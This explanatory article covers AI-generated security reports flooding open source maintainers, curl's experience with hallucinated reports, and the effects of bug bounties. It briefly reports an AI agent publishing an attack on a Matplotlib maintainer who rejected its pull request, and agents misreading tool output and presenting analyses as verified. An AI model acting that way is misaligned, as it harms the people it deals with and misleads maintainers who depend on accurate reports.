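# AI-generated vulnerability reports and the Linux Foundation's March 2026 grant for open source security

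## The grant and the two pressures reported behind it

AI-generated vulnerability reports are reports of possible security flaws in software, written wholly or partly with a language model. By early 2026, some open source projects were receiving them faster than maintainers could check them. On 17 March 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit whose projects include Linux and Kubernetes, announced $12.5 million in grants from seven AI and technology companies to help maintainers handle the reports.

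Press coverage attributed the load to two sources. People with little security knowledge were asking chatbots to find flaws and forwarding the answers unchecked, often in the hope of a reward. Autonomous tools from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms were also finding real flaws. False and true reports arrive through the same channel and can look much alike until someone checks them.

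### Who receives the reports

Anyone may read, use and change open source software. A maintainer reviews the changes others propose to a project and decides what it releases, and most maintainers do this without pay. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* draws on a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers, in which 60% called themselves unpaid hobbyists, the same share as a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* splits that 60% into the 44% of respondents who would have liked some pay and the 16% who did not want any. For 24% of all respondents, maintenance was an explicit part of a salaried job.

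Security work is hard to fit in alongside this. Michael Winser, co-founder of Alpha-Omega, one of the two bodies that manage the grant, said on the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the software industry had been making commitments that depended on other people's time, and that nobody can buy more of a volunteer's nights and weekends. Expertise is also scarce. Someone who knows file compression formats well may know little about securing the systems that build and test the code.

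A week before the announcement, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* reported rough estimates from Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the grant's other manager. The estimates came from conversations with maintainers, and nobody timed the work. A popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one perhaps one a month, and each report could take a maintainer two to eight hours. Some projects were now getting hundreds at once. At that rate, one hundred reports would take 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty full working weeks for one person, and even the low end is far more time than a volunteer has to give.

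### One report, from private message to CVE

curl is a tool and software library for transferring data over networks. The project publishes every security report once it has dealt with it, so outsiders can follow a report from start to finish. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl found by the company's new OSS Scanner. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts alongside it, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ranked the flaw among the project's worst in a long time.

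A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone break a security guarantee the software should give. This one was a "use-after-free", in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. The attack starts when curl uploads data to a malicious server over HTTP/2, a protocol that runs several transfers over one connection. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer. curl ends the transfer but keeps a pointer to its record of the transfer, and the application then frees that record. During the final clean-up, curl requests memory for incoming data, receives the block where the record used to be, and fills it with bytes from the server. When curl next follows the old pointer, it can run code the attacker supplied.

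People report serious flaws to curl through HackerOne, a website where only the reporter and the project's security team can read the reports. This secrecy is part of coordinated disclosure, in which the reporter tells the project privately and gives it time to release a fix before making the flaw public. GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* compares this to telling a household that its front door lock is faulty without announcing it to the street. Custom determines how long the reporter waits. According to OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, the coordination centre CERT/CC publishes after 45 days, with few exceptions, even if no fix exists, while Google's policy allows 90.

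The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a report is true, how serious it is and what to do about it. Under the OpenSSF guide, a report describes a vulnerability if the behaviour compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. A report that doesn't meet this test may still describe an ordinary bug, a feature request or intended behaviour. Anything a person or tool has flagged as a possible flaw is called a finding until a maintainer rules on it. It becomes a confirmed vulnerability if the maintainers accept it, or a false positive if it turns out not to be a flaw of the kind claimed.

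Most reports to curl end at triage. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, wrote that triage takes anywhere from hours to several days and usually involves several of the team's seven members. Tong's report took only hours to confirm. It included a reproducer, an input or script that triggers the failure so that others can check it, packaged in an environment that the team could simply run, which probably saved a good deal of the usual work.

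The team rated the flaw "high", the second-highest of curl's four severity levels. It did not choose "critical" because an attacker would need an upload of roughly the right size, detailed knowledge of curl and a particular arrangement of memory on the victim's machine, and most attempts would only crash the program. The rating was still unusual, since only two of about eighty confirmed curl vulnerabilities were rated above "medium" in the five years or so before September 2025.

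For flaws this serious, curl's disclosure policy tells the team to write the fix in a private branch and merge it into the public code no more than 48 hours before release. Otherwise, anyone reading the public code could work out the attack from the fix. But curl's automated tests run only on public code, so these fixes get less testing than others. The OpenSSF guide warns that automated test systems also cannot reach GitHub's private workspace for security fixes, so maintainers who use it must run the tests themselves.

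In the last week the curl team also warns the makers of open source operating systems, who need time to prepare their updates. The team writes an advisory that explains the mistake and lists the affected versions, and assigns a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Tong's finding became CVE-2026-92392. Because of it, the team released curl 8.23.0 two weeks early, on 14 October, 29 days after the report. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg counted twenty-one less severe vulnerabilities that the same release would fix.

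A minor flaw can take just as long to fix. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) describes another use-after-free, this one of low severity. The project received the report on 5 August 2026 and released a fix 28 days later. The release schedule seems to matter about as much as the flaw's severity. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg gave the volume of incoming reports as the only reason for the change.

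### The announcement of 17 March

The Linux Foundation (2026) named seven funders: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. They belong to five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub and Google DeepMind is part of Google. *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, by two Google vice presidents (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026), groups them in much the same way. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, both security initiatives within the foundation, manage the money.

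AWS contributed $2.5 million of the $12.5 million. That is consistent with an equal split among five groups, but the announcement doesn't list the other amounts.

Alpha-Omega had made over 70 grants by then, totalling over $20 million. Winser told OpenSSF that it began with about $5 million, which Microsoft and Google set aside before anyone had settled how to spend it, and that it still has no full-time staff. It pays for security engineers who work inside a whole software ecosystem, such as Python's. It also funds the registries where developers download code packages, outside audits of individual projects, and some experiments. OpenSSF (2026) reported in *Leading Tech Coalition Invests $12.5 Million* that Alpha-Omega spent $5.8 million across 14 projects in 2025, with more than 60 audits and similar engagements. The new money is about twice what Alpha-Omega spent that year, though Alpha-Omega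 shares it with OpenSSF.

Several funders described this record as proven, and Winser said in the foundation's press release that it had proved targeted investment works. On the podcast, Winser was more cautious and said that Alpha-Omega measures the effect of its work anecdotally for now. AWS cites two high-severity fixes in Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, and better malware detection in Python's package registry. These concrete results came from audits and staffing, however, and are little evidence of whether a grant can reduce the burden on maintainers from a large volume of incoming reports. The plans for doing that were still general, and Techzine's *Linux Foundation receives $12.5 million for open source security* noted that the announcement gave few practical details.

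### How the cause was described

In its press release, the Linux Foundation described an "unprecedented influx of security findings", many of them from automated systems. "Findings" can include both real and false reports. But the preceding sentence is about AI speeding up "vulnerability discovery", which suggests real flaws, and the release never mentions false reports or "slop", the maintainers' word for worthless AI output. In the same release, Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel warned that grants alone would not solve the problem. He spoke of AI-generated security reports, also without distinguishing real ones from false ones. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Invest $12.5 Million in Open Source Security* kept close to the foundation's wording.

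Two of the funders were blunter on the same day. AWS wrote that many of the reports were of very low quality and used the term "AI slop". GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* describes a low signal-to-noise ratio in what maintainers receive. A suspicious reader could suspect that the vague wording was meant to protect the funders, since companies that sell the models look better if the reports describe real vulnerabilities rather than invented ones, but these two funders were openly critical of the reports.

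Some press coverage gave only one cause. According to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*, the grant's aim was to try to eliminate slop, which suggests that the reports were simply false. heise's *AI Slop vs. Open Source* instead describes a flood of AI-generated requests to change code, which it attributes to tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code that let people without a technical background send them. Yet its main example is the end of curl's bug bounty in January 2026. A bug bounty pays outsiders for confirmed vulnerabilities, so the example concerns security reports rather than proposed code changes.

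Other accounts named both pressures. It's FOSS's *AI Companies Put $12.5M Into Open Source Security* mentions both legitimate and hallucinated findings, although the one case it describes, curl again, involves only slop. Techzine described a problem of both volume and quality. Axios opened with AI-written reports that lacked detail, then warned that better models would make things worse by finding more real flaws. It mentioned more than 500 flaws that Anthropic said its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found.

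In that article, Robinson's evidence is that many people sending reports could no longer answer a maintainer's follow-up questions, which Robinson took as a sign that AI had produced the findings. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the reports were correct, because a person can forward a correct finding without understanding it.

The accounts that describe both pressures, slop reports and real vulnerabilities, best fit the facts of March 2026. They do not establish how large each pressure was, and none includes a count across projects. AWS argued that for some purposes the proportion hardly matters, since both kinds of report demand a quick response at scale. This is true for the first hour or two of a maintainer's time. After that, the maintainer can close a false report but still has to prepare a fix, an advisory and a release for a real vulnerability.

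### Why pull requests are a different matter

This coverage mixes false security reports, true security reports, and low-quality pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the maintainers can merge or reject. GitHub mentioned automated pull requests and security reports in the same sentence, and AWS moved from discussing bad bug reports to discussing projects that had stopped accepting outside code. Axios confused pull requests with reports. It described an AI agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, after he rejected what the article calls an "autonomous report". The agent's apology the next day refers to "the PR", so Shambaugh had rejected a pull request.

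The discussion below covers the two kinds of security report. Pull requests take up the same people's time, but they are much easier to screen automatically, and GitHub has already built some tools for this. Since February 2026, a project can turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who already have permission to change its code (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, GitHub added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, with a bypass list for people the project trusts (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026).

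These rules are based on who submits pull requests and how often, so nobody has to read the code to apply them. A project that rejects a good pull request by mistake usually loses only an improvement. Automated tests can also run on a public pull request before a maintainer opens it. They do not show whether a change is wanted, but they catch many changes that do not work.

None of this works well for security reports. Most of curl's reports come from people who have never sent the project anything before, often under a pseudonym, so filtering by the sender's record would reject valid reports along with false ones. Rejecting a valid report leaves users exposed to a flaw that someone else may find. A project also cannot dismiss a real vulnerability by refusing to assign it a CVE number because, as Stenberg points out, the CVE system has an appeals process and another body will assign the number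 instead.

The two overlap somewhat. A pull request may contain the fix for a real vulnerability, and curl now prefers to receive minor flaws that way. Such a submission counts here as a security report, whatever form it takes. The overlap also limits what the platform's controls can do. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) describes a newer setting that lets a project accept issues, which are public bug reports, only from collaborators. If curl turned that on, it would shut out the strangers it has just asked to report minor vulnerabilities there.

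## What a hallucinated vulnerability report is

A hallucinated report is a security report in which a language model made up the evidence, such as a function, a crash, a debugger session or the commands for reproducing a failure. It is one kind of "AI slop", a term some people use for anything made with the help of AI. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines slop more narrowly, as machine-generated security reports, attack demonstrations and patches that read fluently but depend on invented facts or broken reasoning.

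A maintainer can check a report's evidence against the code, but can usually only guess from the style whether a model wrote the report. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg described a growing amount of "human slop", which wastes just as much time as AI slop. The curl team often suspects that these reports came from an AI but can't tell.

### A false report about HTTP/3

On 4 May 2025 a HackerOne user called evilginx sent curl a report titled *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, which Stenberg now shows in talks. HTTP/3 is the successor to HTTP/2, and a stream is one of the transfers that share a connection. According to the report, a malicious server could tell curl that streams 3 and 7 depend on each other. curl would then follow the loop, overwrite its own memory and crash, or possibly run the attacker's code.

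The report has all the parts of a careful one. It contains a patch that turns aioquic, a Python library for HTTP/3, into a malicious server, along with the server's code and a script to launch the attack. It also contains instructions for GDB, a debugger that can pause a program and inspect its memory, and the expected output. But Stenberg's slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, list the function, the GDB session, the crash and the register contents under the heading "LIES".

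The crash supposedly happens in `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, a function that doesn't exist. The name sounds plausible because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3 connections, and HTTP/3 does have priority frames. HTTP/3 also doesn't have stream dependencies, which were a feature of HTTP/2.

The debugger session appears under the heading "Expected Output", though a real session would record what had happened on the reporter's machine. The report also gives the contents of r15, one of the registers where the processor holds the values it is working on, as `0x4141414141414141`. In that notation 41 is the code for the letter A, and the server script sends long runs of As. Security testers often fill memory with As because they are easy to spot after an overflow, so a textbook example would show this value.

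The patch also shows signs of fabrication. Its two version identifiers, 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, look like placeholders, and its header lists nine new lines, but only five follow. The security researcher Harry Sintonen pointed out that a patch to imaginary code makes the attack impossible to reproduce. He added that a sender who is challenged can always refer to an older or newer version of the software.

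curl closed the report as "not applicable". Stenberg told the FOSDEM conference in February 2026 that he had been inexperienced and had wasted far too much time on it, as Brockmeier (2026) reported in *Open source security in spite of AI*. Other projects have received similar reports. In a reply to a post by the Linux kernel developer Christian Brauner, someone from systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux machines, described at least four in two weeks. Their "reproducers" used commands that do not exist.

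### How a chatbot comes to write one

Someone who asks a chatbot to find the security flaw in a piece of code assumes that there is one. A language model writes its answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and the likely answer to that request is a vulnerability report. The model was trained on many real reports, so it can supply the usual headings, severity rating and attack script. When the report needs a fact the model lacks, such as the address where the program crashed, the model makes up something plausible. It can also write debugger output without running a debugger.

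Experiments support this account. Ding and colleagues' survey cites a 2024 study by Ullah and colleagues in which models reported vulnerabilities in safe code. In another study by Zhang and colleagues, renaming variables changed the models' verdicts, although the program worked as before. A false premise in the prompt can also make models miss problems. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested two models on "code smells", signs of poor design such as overlong functions. Llama 3.1 found half of the overlong functions with neutral prompts and almost none with misleading ones. The worst results came from a prompt stating that the code had already passed an automated check.

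Code smells are not vulnerabilities, and Llama 3.1 is from 2024, so these results explain the false reports of 2024 and 2025 better than they predict what current models do. Stenberg wrote in *"ignore the slop"* (2026) that hallucinated reports to curl had almost disappeared since the spring.

The model's answer becomes a security report only when someone sends it. Anyone who had tried to run the HTTP/3 attack would have found that it didn't work. But Stenberg calls the sender a "copy-and-paste proxy" in his FOSDEM slides, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026). When a maintainer asks a question, the sender pastes it into the chatbot and returns the answer, often an apology followed by a new story. Many senders believe they are helping, since they don't know that a model can describe a flaw on request whether or not one exists.

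### Why refuting a report takes so long

A maintainer can often confirm a true report by running its reproducer and watching the program fail. A reproducer that does nothing is much weaker evidence that the report is false, because the failure might need a different operating system or build of curl. If the report names a function that curl doesn't have, the function might belong to another library, or the sender might have got its name wrong. People make these mistakes in true reports too, so the maintainer has to rule out innocent explanations before dismissing a hallucinated report, which the sender needed only a prompt to produce.

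Stenberg described such reports in January 2024 in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. On 28 December 2023, a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, in curl's code for the WebSocket protocol. The report was neat and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times within nineteen minutes without finding the overflow. He asked where it was, received one invented explanation after another, and closed the report that afternoon. An earlier report had taken him little time because its sender mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

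By July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four members of the security team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Eight slop reports had arrived in the previous week, which at that rate would take 12 to 96 hours. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl.

Maintainers also can no longer take clear, well-organised writing as a sign that the reporter did careful work, because language models now let anyone produce it. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd similarly argues in *sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* that convincing text has become easy to produce but is still hard to check. In early 2026 Bugcrowd's queue of unchecked reports grew by 334% in three weeks, almost entirely from low-quality submissions. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation wrote in *Respecting maintainer time should be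 in security policies* that long reports add to maintainers' work even when they are true.

Some false reports enter vulnerability databases without anyone refuting them. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository. The security firm JFrog found that 54 of them were AI fabrications, including supposedly critical flaws in the database engine SQLite. The fabricated CVEs had still reached the US government's vulnerability database, one of them with the maximum severity score of 10. A CVE number therefore does not prove that a project's maintainers have confirmed the flaw.

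### Other reports that look similar

Many reports written with AI are correct, and most wrong reports are not hallucinated, so it helps to ask separately whether the evidence is real and whether the software has a flaw.

| Kind of report | Is the evidence real? | Is there a flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated report | No, a model made it up | Almost never |
| Scanner's false positive | Yes, the flagged code exists | No, the scanner's rule was too broad |
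| Honest human mistake | Yes, but the sender misread it | No |
| Real bug with inflated severity | Yes | Yes, but a lesser one than claimed |
| True report written up by AI | Yes | Yes |

A code scanner checks source code against fixed rules without running it. Many scanners flag every use of `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. If the surrounding code already checks the length, the warning is a false positive, but it still points to a real line of code, so the maintainer can check that line and dismiss the warning quickly.

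A chatbot can turn such a warning into a confident account of a remote attack, as Ding and colleagues also describe. Stenberg's public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, had 36 entries in November 2025, five with `strcpy` in the title. Such a report is hallucinated if the model added false facts, such as a crash that never happened. If the model only repeated the scanner's warning in better prose, the report is still an ordinary false positive.

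The mistake alone isn't enough to tell whether a person or an AI made it. One report on Stenberg's list objects that curl can read local files through addresses beginning with `file://`, which is the intended purpose of those addresses. His FOSDEM slides include nearly the same complaint as an example of a bad report that can be written without AI. However, people who make an honest mistake can usually explain what they did and saw. Stenberg said in 2024 that the curl project had always received plenty of rubbish reports but could usually discard them quickly.

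Whether a report inflates severity is a matter of judgement, and Stenberg finds both AI models and human reporters poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability. He refuses to use the word "slop" for true reports written by AI. He wrote in October 2026 that curl had received hundreds of reports in recent months, that AI had played some part in all of them, and that they were typically accurate but far too wordy.

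Maintainers also seem to respond differently to a report when AI found the bug than when AI helped someone describe it. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports of all kinds from 101 open source projects. Maintainers did more to validate reports that people had written with AI help, and followed up less on reports of bugs that AI had discovered.

### A real crash with an impossible trigger

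The definition is harder to apply when the code exists and fails, but only under conditions an attacker could never bring about. The developer defnull gives several examples in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*. In one, an internal function crashed on malformed text. The demonstration called the function directly, bypassing its usual checks, and the reporter never showed how an outsider could reach it. In another, an attacker could run code on a server by sending it a malicious cookie, but only if they already had the secret key the server uses to sign its cookies.

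Both demonstrations could be genuine, and an unrealistic attack alone does not make a report hallucinated. That depends on how the report presents the missing condition. If it openly assumes that the key has leaked, a maintainer can judge that assumption, and the report is at worst a false positive. If it falsely states that network data reaches the internal function unchecked, part of its evidence is invented, so the report is hallucinated even though the crash is real.

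A maintainer who dismissed every report that depends on an unlikely condition would miss some bugs worth fixing. defnull accepts that a project should fix a bug that makes another common failure much worse, though usually in public and without a CVE. The cookie example comes close to that. A leaked key would ordinarily let an attacker forge cookies, but here it would give the attacker control of the server.

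defnull sees invented conditions most often when someone asks a model to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. That fits the explanation above: the request presupposes a flaw, and if the code doesn't contain one, the model can still make up the circumstances in which it would.

### The warnings of 2024

In a January 2024 post, Stenberg predicted most of what followed. He expected more AI-generated rubbish because models were easy to use and the burden fell on the receiving project, as with email spam. He also expected useful AI bug-finding tools to appear eventually, and thought even a small human check would greatly improve their results. He warned against rejecting reports just because they sounded machine-written, since people who aren't fluent in English may use AI to translate a real finding.

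In December 2024 Larson wrote that the problem had spread beyond curl. He handled security reports for several widely used Python projects, including the language's main implementation and its package installer, pip, according to Security Boulevard's *AI Slop is Hurting Security* (2024). In *Slop security reports for open source* (2024), Larson allowed for causes other than language models, such as faulty scans and reporters who had not thought critically. The new reports took time to refute because they looked legitimate at first glance. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* passes on Larson's advice to treat such reports as if they were malicious.

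That advice suits a maintainer with limited time, but it is probably wrong about many of the senders. Stenberg came to think that a lot of them sincerely meant to help, which made them harder to deter.

### Why declarations, bans and shaming failed

In May 2025 Stenberg announced that anyone reporting a flaw to curl through HackerOne would have to say whether they had used AI to find it or to write the report. Those who said yes could expect questions to test whether they understood what they had reported. According to Brockmeier, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Admitting it brought extra work, and the team had no way to prove that someone who denied it was lying.

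The question was also based on the assumption that AI use was a sign of a bad report. That was reasonable then, because curl had not yet received a valid report made with AI help. Seventeen months later, every sender could truthfully have answered yes, so the answer would not have helped the team identify bad reports.

curl also began banning anyone who sent slop, at once and without a warning. But a banned user could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable, which may worry an established researcher but means little to someone with a new account. There were also too many senders for individual bans to matter much.

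Public shaming worked somewhat better. Stenberg published the bad reports and ridiculed them. In January 2026, It's FOSS quoted him as hoping this would teach people never to report a flaw they did not understand and could not reproduce. He told FOSDEM that it had helped to some degree but had not stopped the reports. His list of bad reports grew from 21 entries in mid-July 2025 to 36 by late November. Ridicule does little to deter someone using a pseudonym, and a first-time reporter who trusts a chatbot has probably never seen the list.

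Software that detects AI-written text would not settle the matter either. Ding and colleagues point out that it tries to identify where a text came from, but a maintainer needs to know whether the report is true.

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines the policies of 67 open source projects and communities. Some ban AI contributions, some require people to disclose AI use and take responsibility for the result, and some hold every contribution to the same standard of quality. The quality standard is the only one of these rules that maintainers can apply without knowing whether someone used AI, but applying it still takes their time.

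### Reports that nobody reads before sending

All these defences depended on a person who could answer questions, lose an account or feel embarrassed. In early 2026 it became less certain that there was such a person behind each report. Axios reported in March that OpenClaw, an open source AI agent, let almost anyone set up a program that would search projects for flaws and submit reports by itself. A chatbot user still had to copy the answer into a form, but an agent could send a report that no human had read, and its owner might be unable to answer questions about it. Axios did not say how many security reports arrived this way.

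Agents can also run code, so in principle they can test a suspected flaw before reporting it, but this helps only if they report the result correctly. Ding and colleagues describe agents that ran security tools with the wrong settings or misread the output, then produced analyses that looked verified. Researchers have studied this failure much less than plain invention. It is also harder for a maintainer to spot, because the tool may really have run even though the agent's account of what it found is false.

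## How bounty money encourages false reports

Until 31 January 2026, curl paid rewards of $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one. Brockmeier reported from FOSDEM that Stenberg suspected these rewards were why people sent curl false reports of flaws that chatbots had invented.

### The argument and an example

The case against bounties has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model makes a plausible report almost free to write.
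2. A bounty gives even a small chance of acceptance a cash value.
3. Rejection costs the sender little or nothing.
4. So people send many reports that are probably false, and the project spends its time checking them.

If this is right, ending the rewards should reduce the number of false reports.

A sender can expect to gain from submitting a report when *pR* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*L*, where *p* is the chance that the project accepts the report, *R* is the reward, *c* is the cost of preparing the report, and *L* is what the sender loses if the project rejects it.

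The curl project paid over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to The Stack, or roughly $1,150 each. To illustrate the incentive with assumed figures, suppose a sender has a 1% chance of acceptance and loses nothing on rejection. The report is then worth about $11. If writing something plausible by hand takes two hours, and the sender values an hour at $20, the report costs $40 and isn't worth sending. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $2, the report becomes worth sending. A hundred such reports would bring the sender about $1,150 on average. At Stenberg's estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, the curl team would need between 150 and 1,200 hours to check them.

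People decide whether to submit a report based on the reward they have heard of and their own guess at the chance of getting it. To someone who expects a 1% chance of $10,000, a report is worth $100 on average. That estimate was probably too high for someone pasting in a chatbot's answer in early 2025, when curl had not yet received a single valid report made with AI help. Stenberg called the top reward a "pipe dream" and said it was why every report was labelled critical. Rejecting these reports may not change what the next newcomer hopes to win.

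Bounty money attracted careless reports even before people used chatbots to write them. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg described "luck seekers" who searched curl's code for suspicious patterns, or ran a basic scanner, and sent in the results without analysing them. About two thirds of the 415 reports curl had received by January 2024 described neither a vulnerability nor an ordinary bug. Most of these were quick to dismiss, so the reward alone did not overload curl, but trouble started once bad reports could look like good ones.

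### curl's bounty, 2019 to 2026

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund for open source run through HackerOne, already paid for reports of some curl flaws when Stenberg announced a second scheme alongside it in September 2018. The curl project's own lasting bounty began in April 2019.

curl's bug bounty worked well for about its first five years. By January 2024 the team had confirmed 64 vulnerabilities, 15% of the reports received. Around April 2025, after six years, Stenberg, posting as bagder, reported totals of 78 confirmed vulnerabilities and 104 ordinary bugs from 520 reports. The confirmed share was still 15%, and the team had marked only 11 reports as AI slop.

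The share of reports that were genuine then fell sharply. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg wrote that only about 5% of the reports sent in the first half of 2025 were genuine vulnerabilities, and the figure for the whole year was below 5%.

curl confirmed 14 vulnerabilities in the fifteen months before April 2025 and about nine in the nine months after, so the bounty kept producing roughly one a month. This suggests that bad reports multiplied while good ones kept arriving at about the same rate.

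Recognisable AI slop accounts for only part of the fall in the confirmed share. Stenberg estimated that it made up about 20% of reports in the first half of 2025. Without those reports, the confirmed share would have been about 6%, still far below 15%. The rest of the fall must have come from AI reports that the team didn't recognise, or from people sending more bad reports of every kind. The incentive argument applies to both, since a reward attracts anyone who thinks a quick report might pay.

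In August 2025 curl's developers discussed leaving HackerOne. In *A future off HackerOne?*, Stenberg (2025) thought people tended to keep GitHub accounts longer, so bans might work slightly better there.

curl decided to end its bounty in January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) describes a week that began with seven reports in sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs and took considerable time to deal with, but none described a vulnerability. In its new policy, curl blamed the bounty for tempting people to invent problems "in bad faith". The project also stopped helping researchers claim rewards from anyone else for curl flaws.

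When someone on Mastodon doubted that ending curl's bug bounty would stop the slop, Stenberg replied that nothing could, but that removing a strong incentive might slow it down, according to heise online's *curl*. Joshua Rogers, a researcher known for finding real bugs with AI, thought ending the bounty was a great idea, etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* reported, although people like him were the ones who stood to lose money.

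curl also moved its reports to GitHub, which went badly. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called it a mistake after less than a month. GitHub emailed the full text of secret reports to the team, and there was no way to turn this off. The team could not publish rejected reports and mark them as invalid, label the slop so as to count it, or discuss a report without the reporter seeing. On 1 March 2026 curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

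### Whether the money explains the reports

Stenberg's post on the end of the bounty includes a comparison by HackerOne that doesn't fit the argument well. Ruby, Node.js and Rails also paid for vulnerabilities but had not seen a rise like curl's. If easily generated text and a cash reward were enough to cause such a rise, those projects should have seen one too. curl may simply be a better-known target, or its C code may make it easier for a chatbot to suggest a memory error, but the comparison doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

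The calm may not have lasted. In March 2026, a Node.js report triager wrote in HeroDevs' *The AI Security Slop Problem* (2026) that AI tools were flooding bug bounties. This is one person's account, published by a company that sells support for outdated software, so it is weaker evidence than a count of reports.

Log4j, a Java logging library, saw a surge in reports. Its bounty offers up to €10,000 for a critical flaw, although the highest reward listed in YesWeHack's *log4j bug bounty program* is €1,750. The Sovereign Tech Resilience programme, a German public fund, pays for the bounty, which also covers two sister projects, Log4cxx and Log4net. In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, the maintainer Piotr Karwasz (ppkarwasz on GitHub, 2026) counted 32 reports between July 2024 and November 2025, fewer than two a month. Then 17 arrived in December, 20 in January and 13 in February. Karwasz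 called this "effectively a denial-of-service situation" and estimated that perhaps one report in twenty described even a minor real issue.

The bounty had been open for seventeen months before the surge, so the reward cannot explain why the surge began in December. Something else must have changed, most likely the tools or the number of people using them. The senders had not moved over from curl, which was still paying bounties at the time. This is consistent with the incentive argument if the reward was only one cause of the surge.

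By spring 2026 the programme had received 140 reports, which led to 10 published vulnerabilities (CVEs), according to Karwasz in *Lessons from Log4Shell*. The first 32 reports led to three of these and the next 108 to seven. The maintainers, two of whom do most of the work on Log4j itself, went from getting about 11 reports for each published vulnerability to about 15. Some of the later reports may still have been waiting for a verdict, so the final ratio could be lower.

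Projects that don't pay bounties can also be flooded with reports. At FOSDEM, someone from a project that had never paid for vulnerabilities told Stenberg that its security reports had risen by 600%, and asked what to do, since it had no bounty to end. Stenberg had already noted in July 2025 that removing the money might not stop senders who sincerely meant to help. A researcher may also want a CVE to list on a CV, and can get one whether or not the project pays.

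The effect of ending curl's bounty is hard to interpret. On 4 February, four days after the bounty ended, Stenberg posted that it "may not make much difference". Three weeks later he wrote that the inflow of reports had fallen substantially, but wondered whether senders had just not found the new address on GitHub yet. The return to HackerOne was a small test of that idea. Senders could use the old address again, but there was still no reward. The hallucinated reports did not return in large numbers, which suggests that the money had attracted them more than the platform had.

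But AI models were improving in the same weeks, so a sender who would have forwarded an invented flaw in 2025 could be forwarding a real one by spring 2026. Maintainers of other projects, including the text editor Vim and glibc, the C library that most Linux systems use, described the same shift to useful reports, which curl's decision about its own bounty cannot have caused. The total number of reports to curl also rose. By 11 April, they were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*.

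False reports fell at curl, as the argument implies, but the effect of ending the rewards cannot be separated from the effect of better models. The rise in volume shows that curl did not need to pay to receive true reports. Stenberg had worried in 2025 that skilled researchers would lose interest, but the loss, if there was one, was too small to notice among the new arrivals.

### Other programmes that stopped or changed

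Several other programmes stopped paying or restricted reports in 2026, and their stated reasons differ. Nextcloud, which makes file storage and sharing software, had the same complaint as curl. Techzine's *Nextcloud ends bug bounty program due to too many low-quality reports* quotes an email in which Nextcloud's security team blamed generic AI reports. The team ended all rewards, even for critical flaws, but kept its HackerOne page open.

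The Internet Bug Bounty, which had run since 2012, stopped taking submissions at the end of March. It had paid out more than $1.5 million, 80% for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) attributes the pause to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports. HackerOne, quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, instead said that AI was helping people find real flaws faster than open source projects could fix them, so the balance between the two kinds of payment no longer made sense. Node.js also stopped paying rewards, though it still accepts reports.

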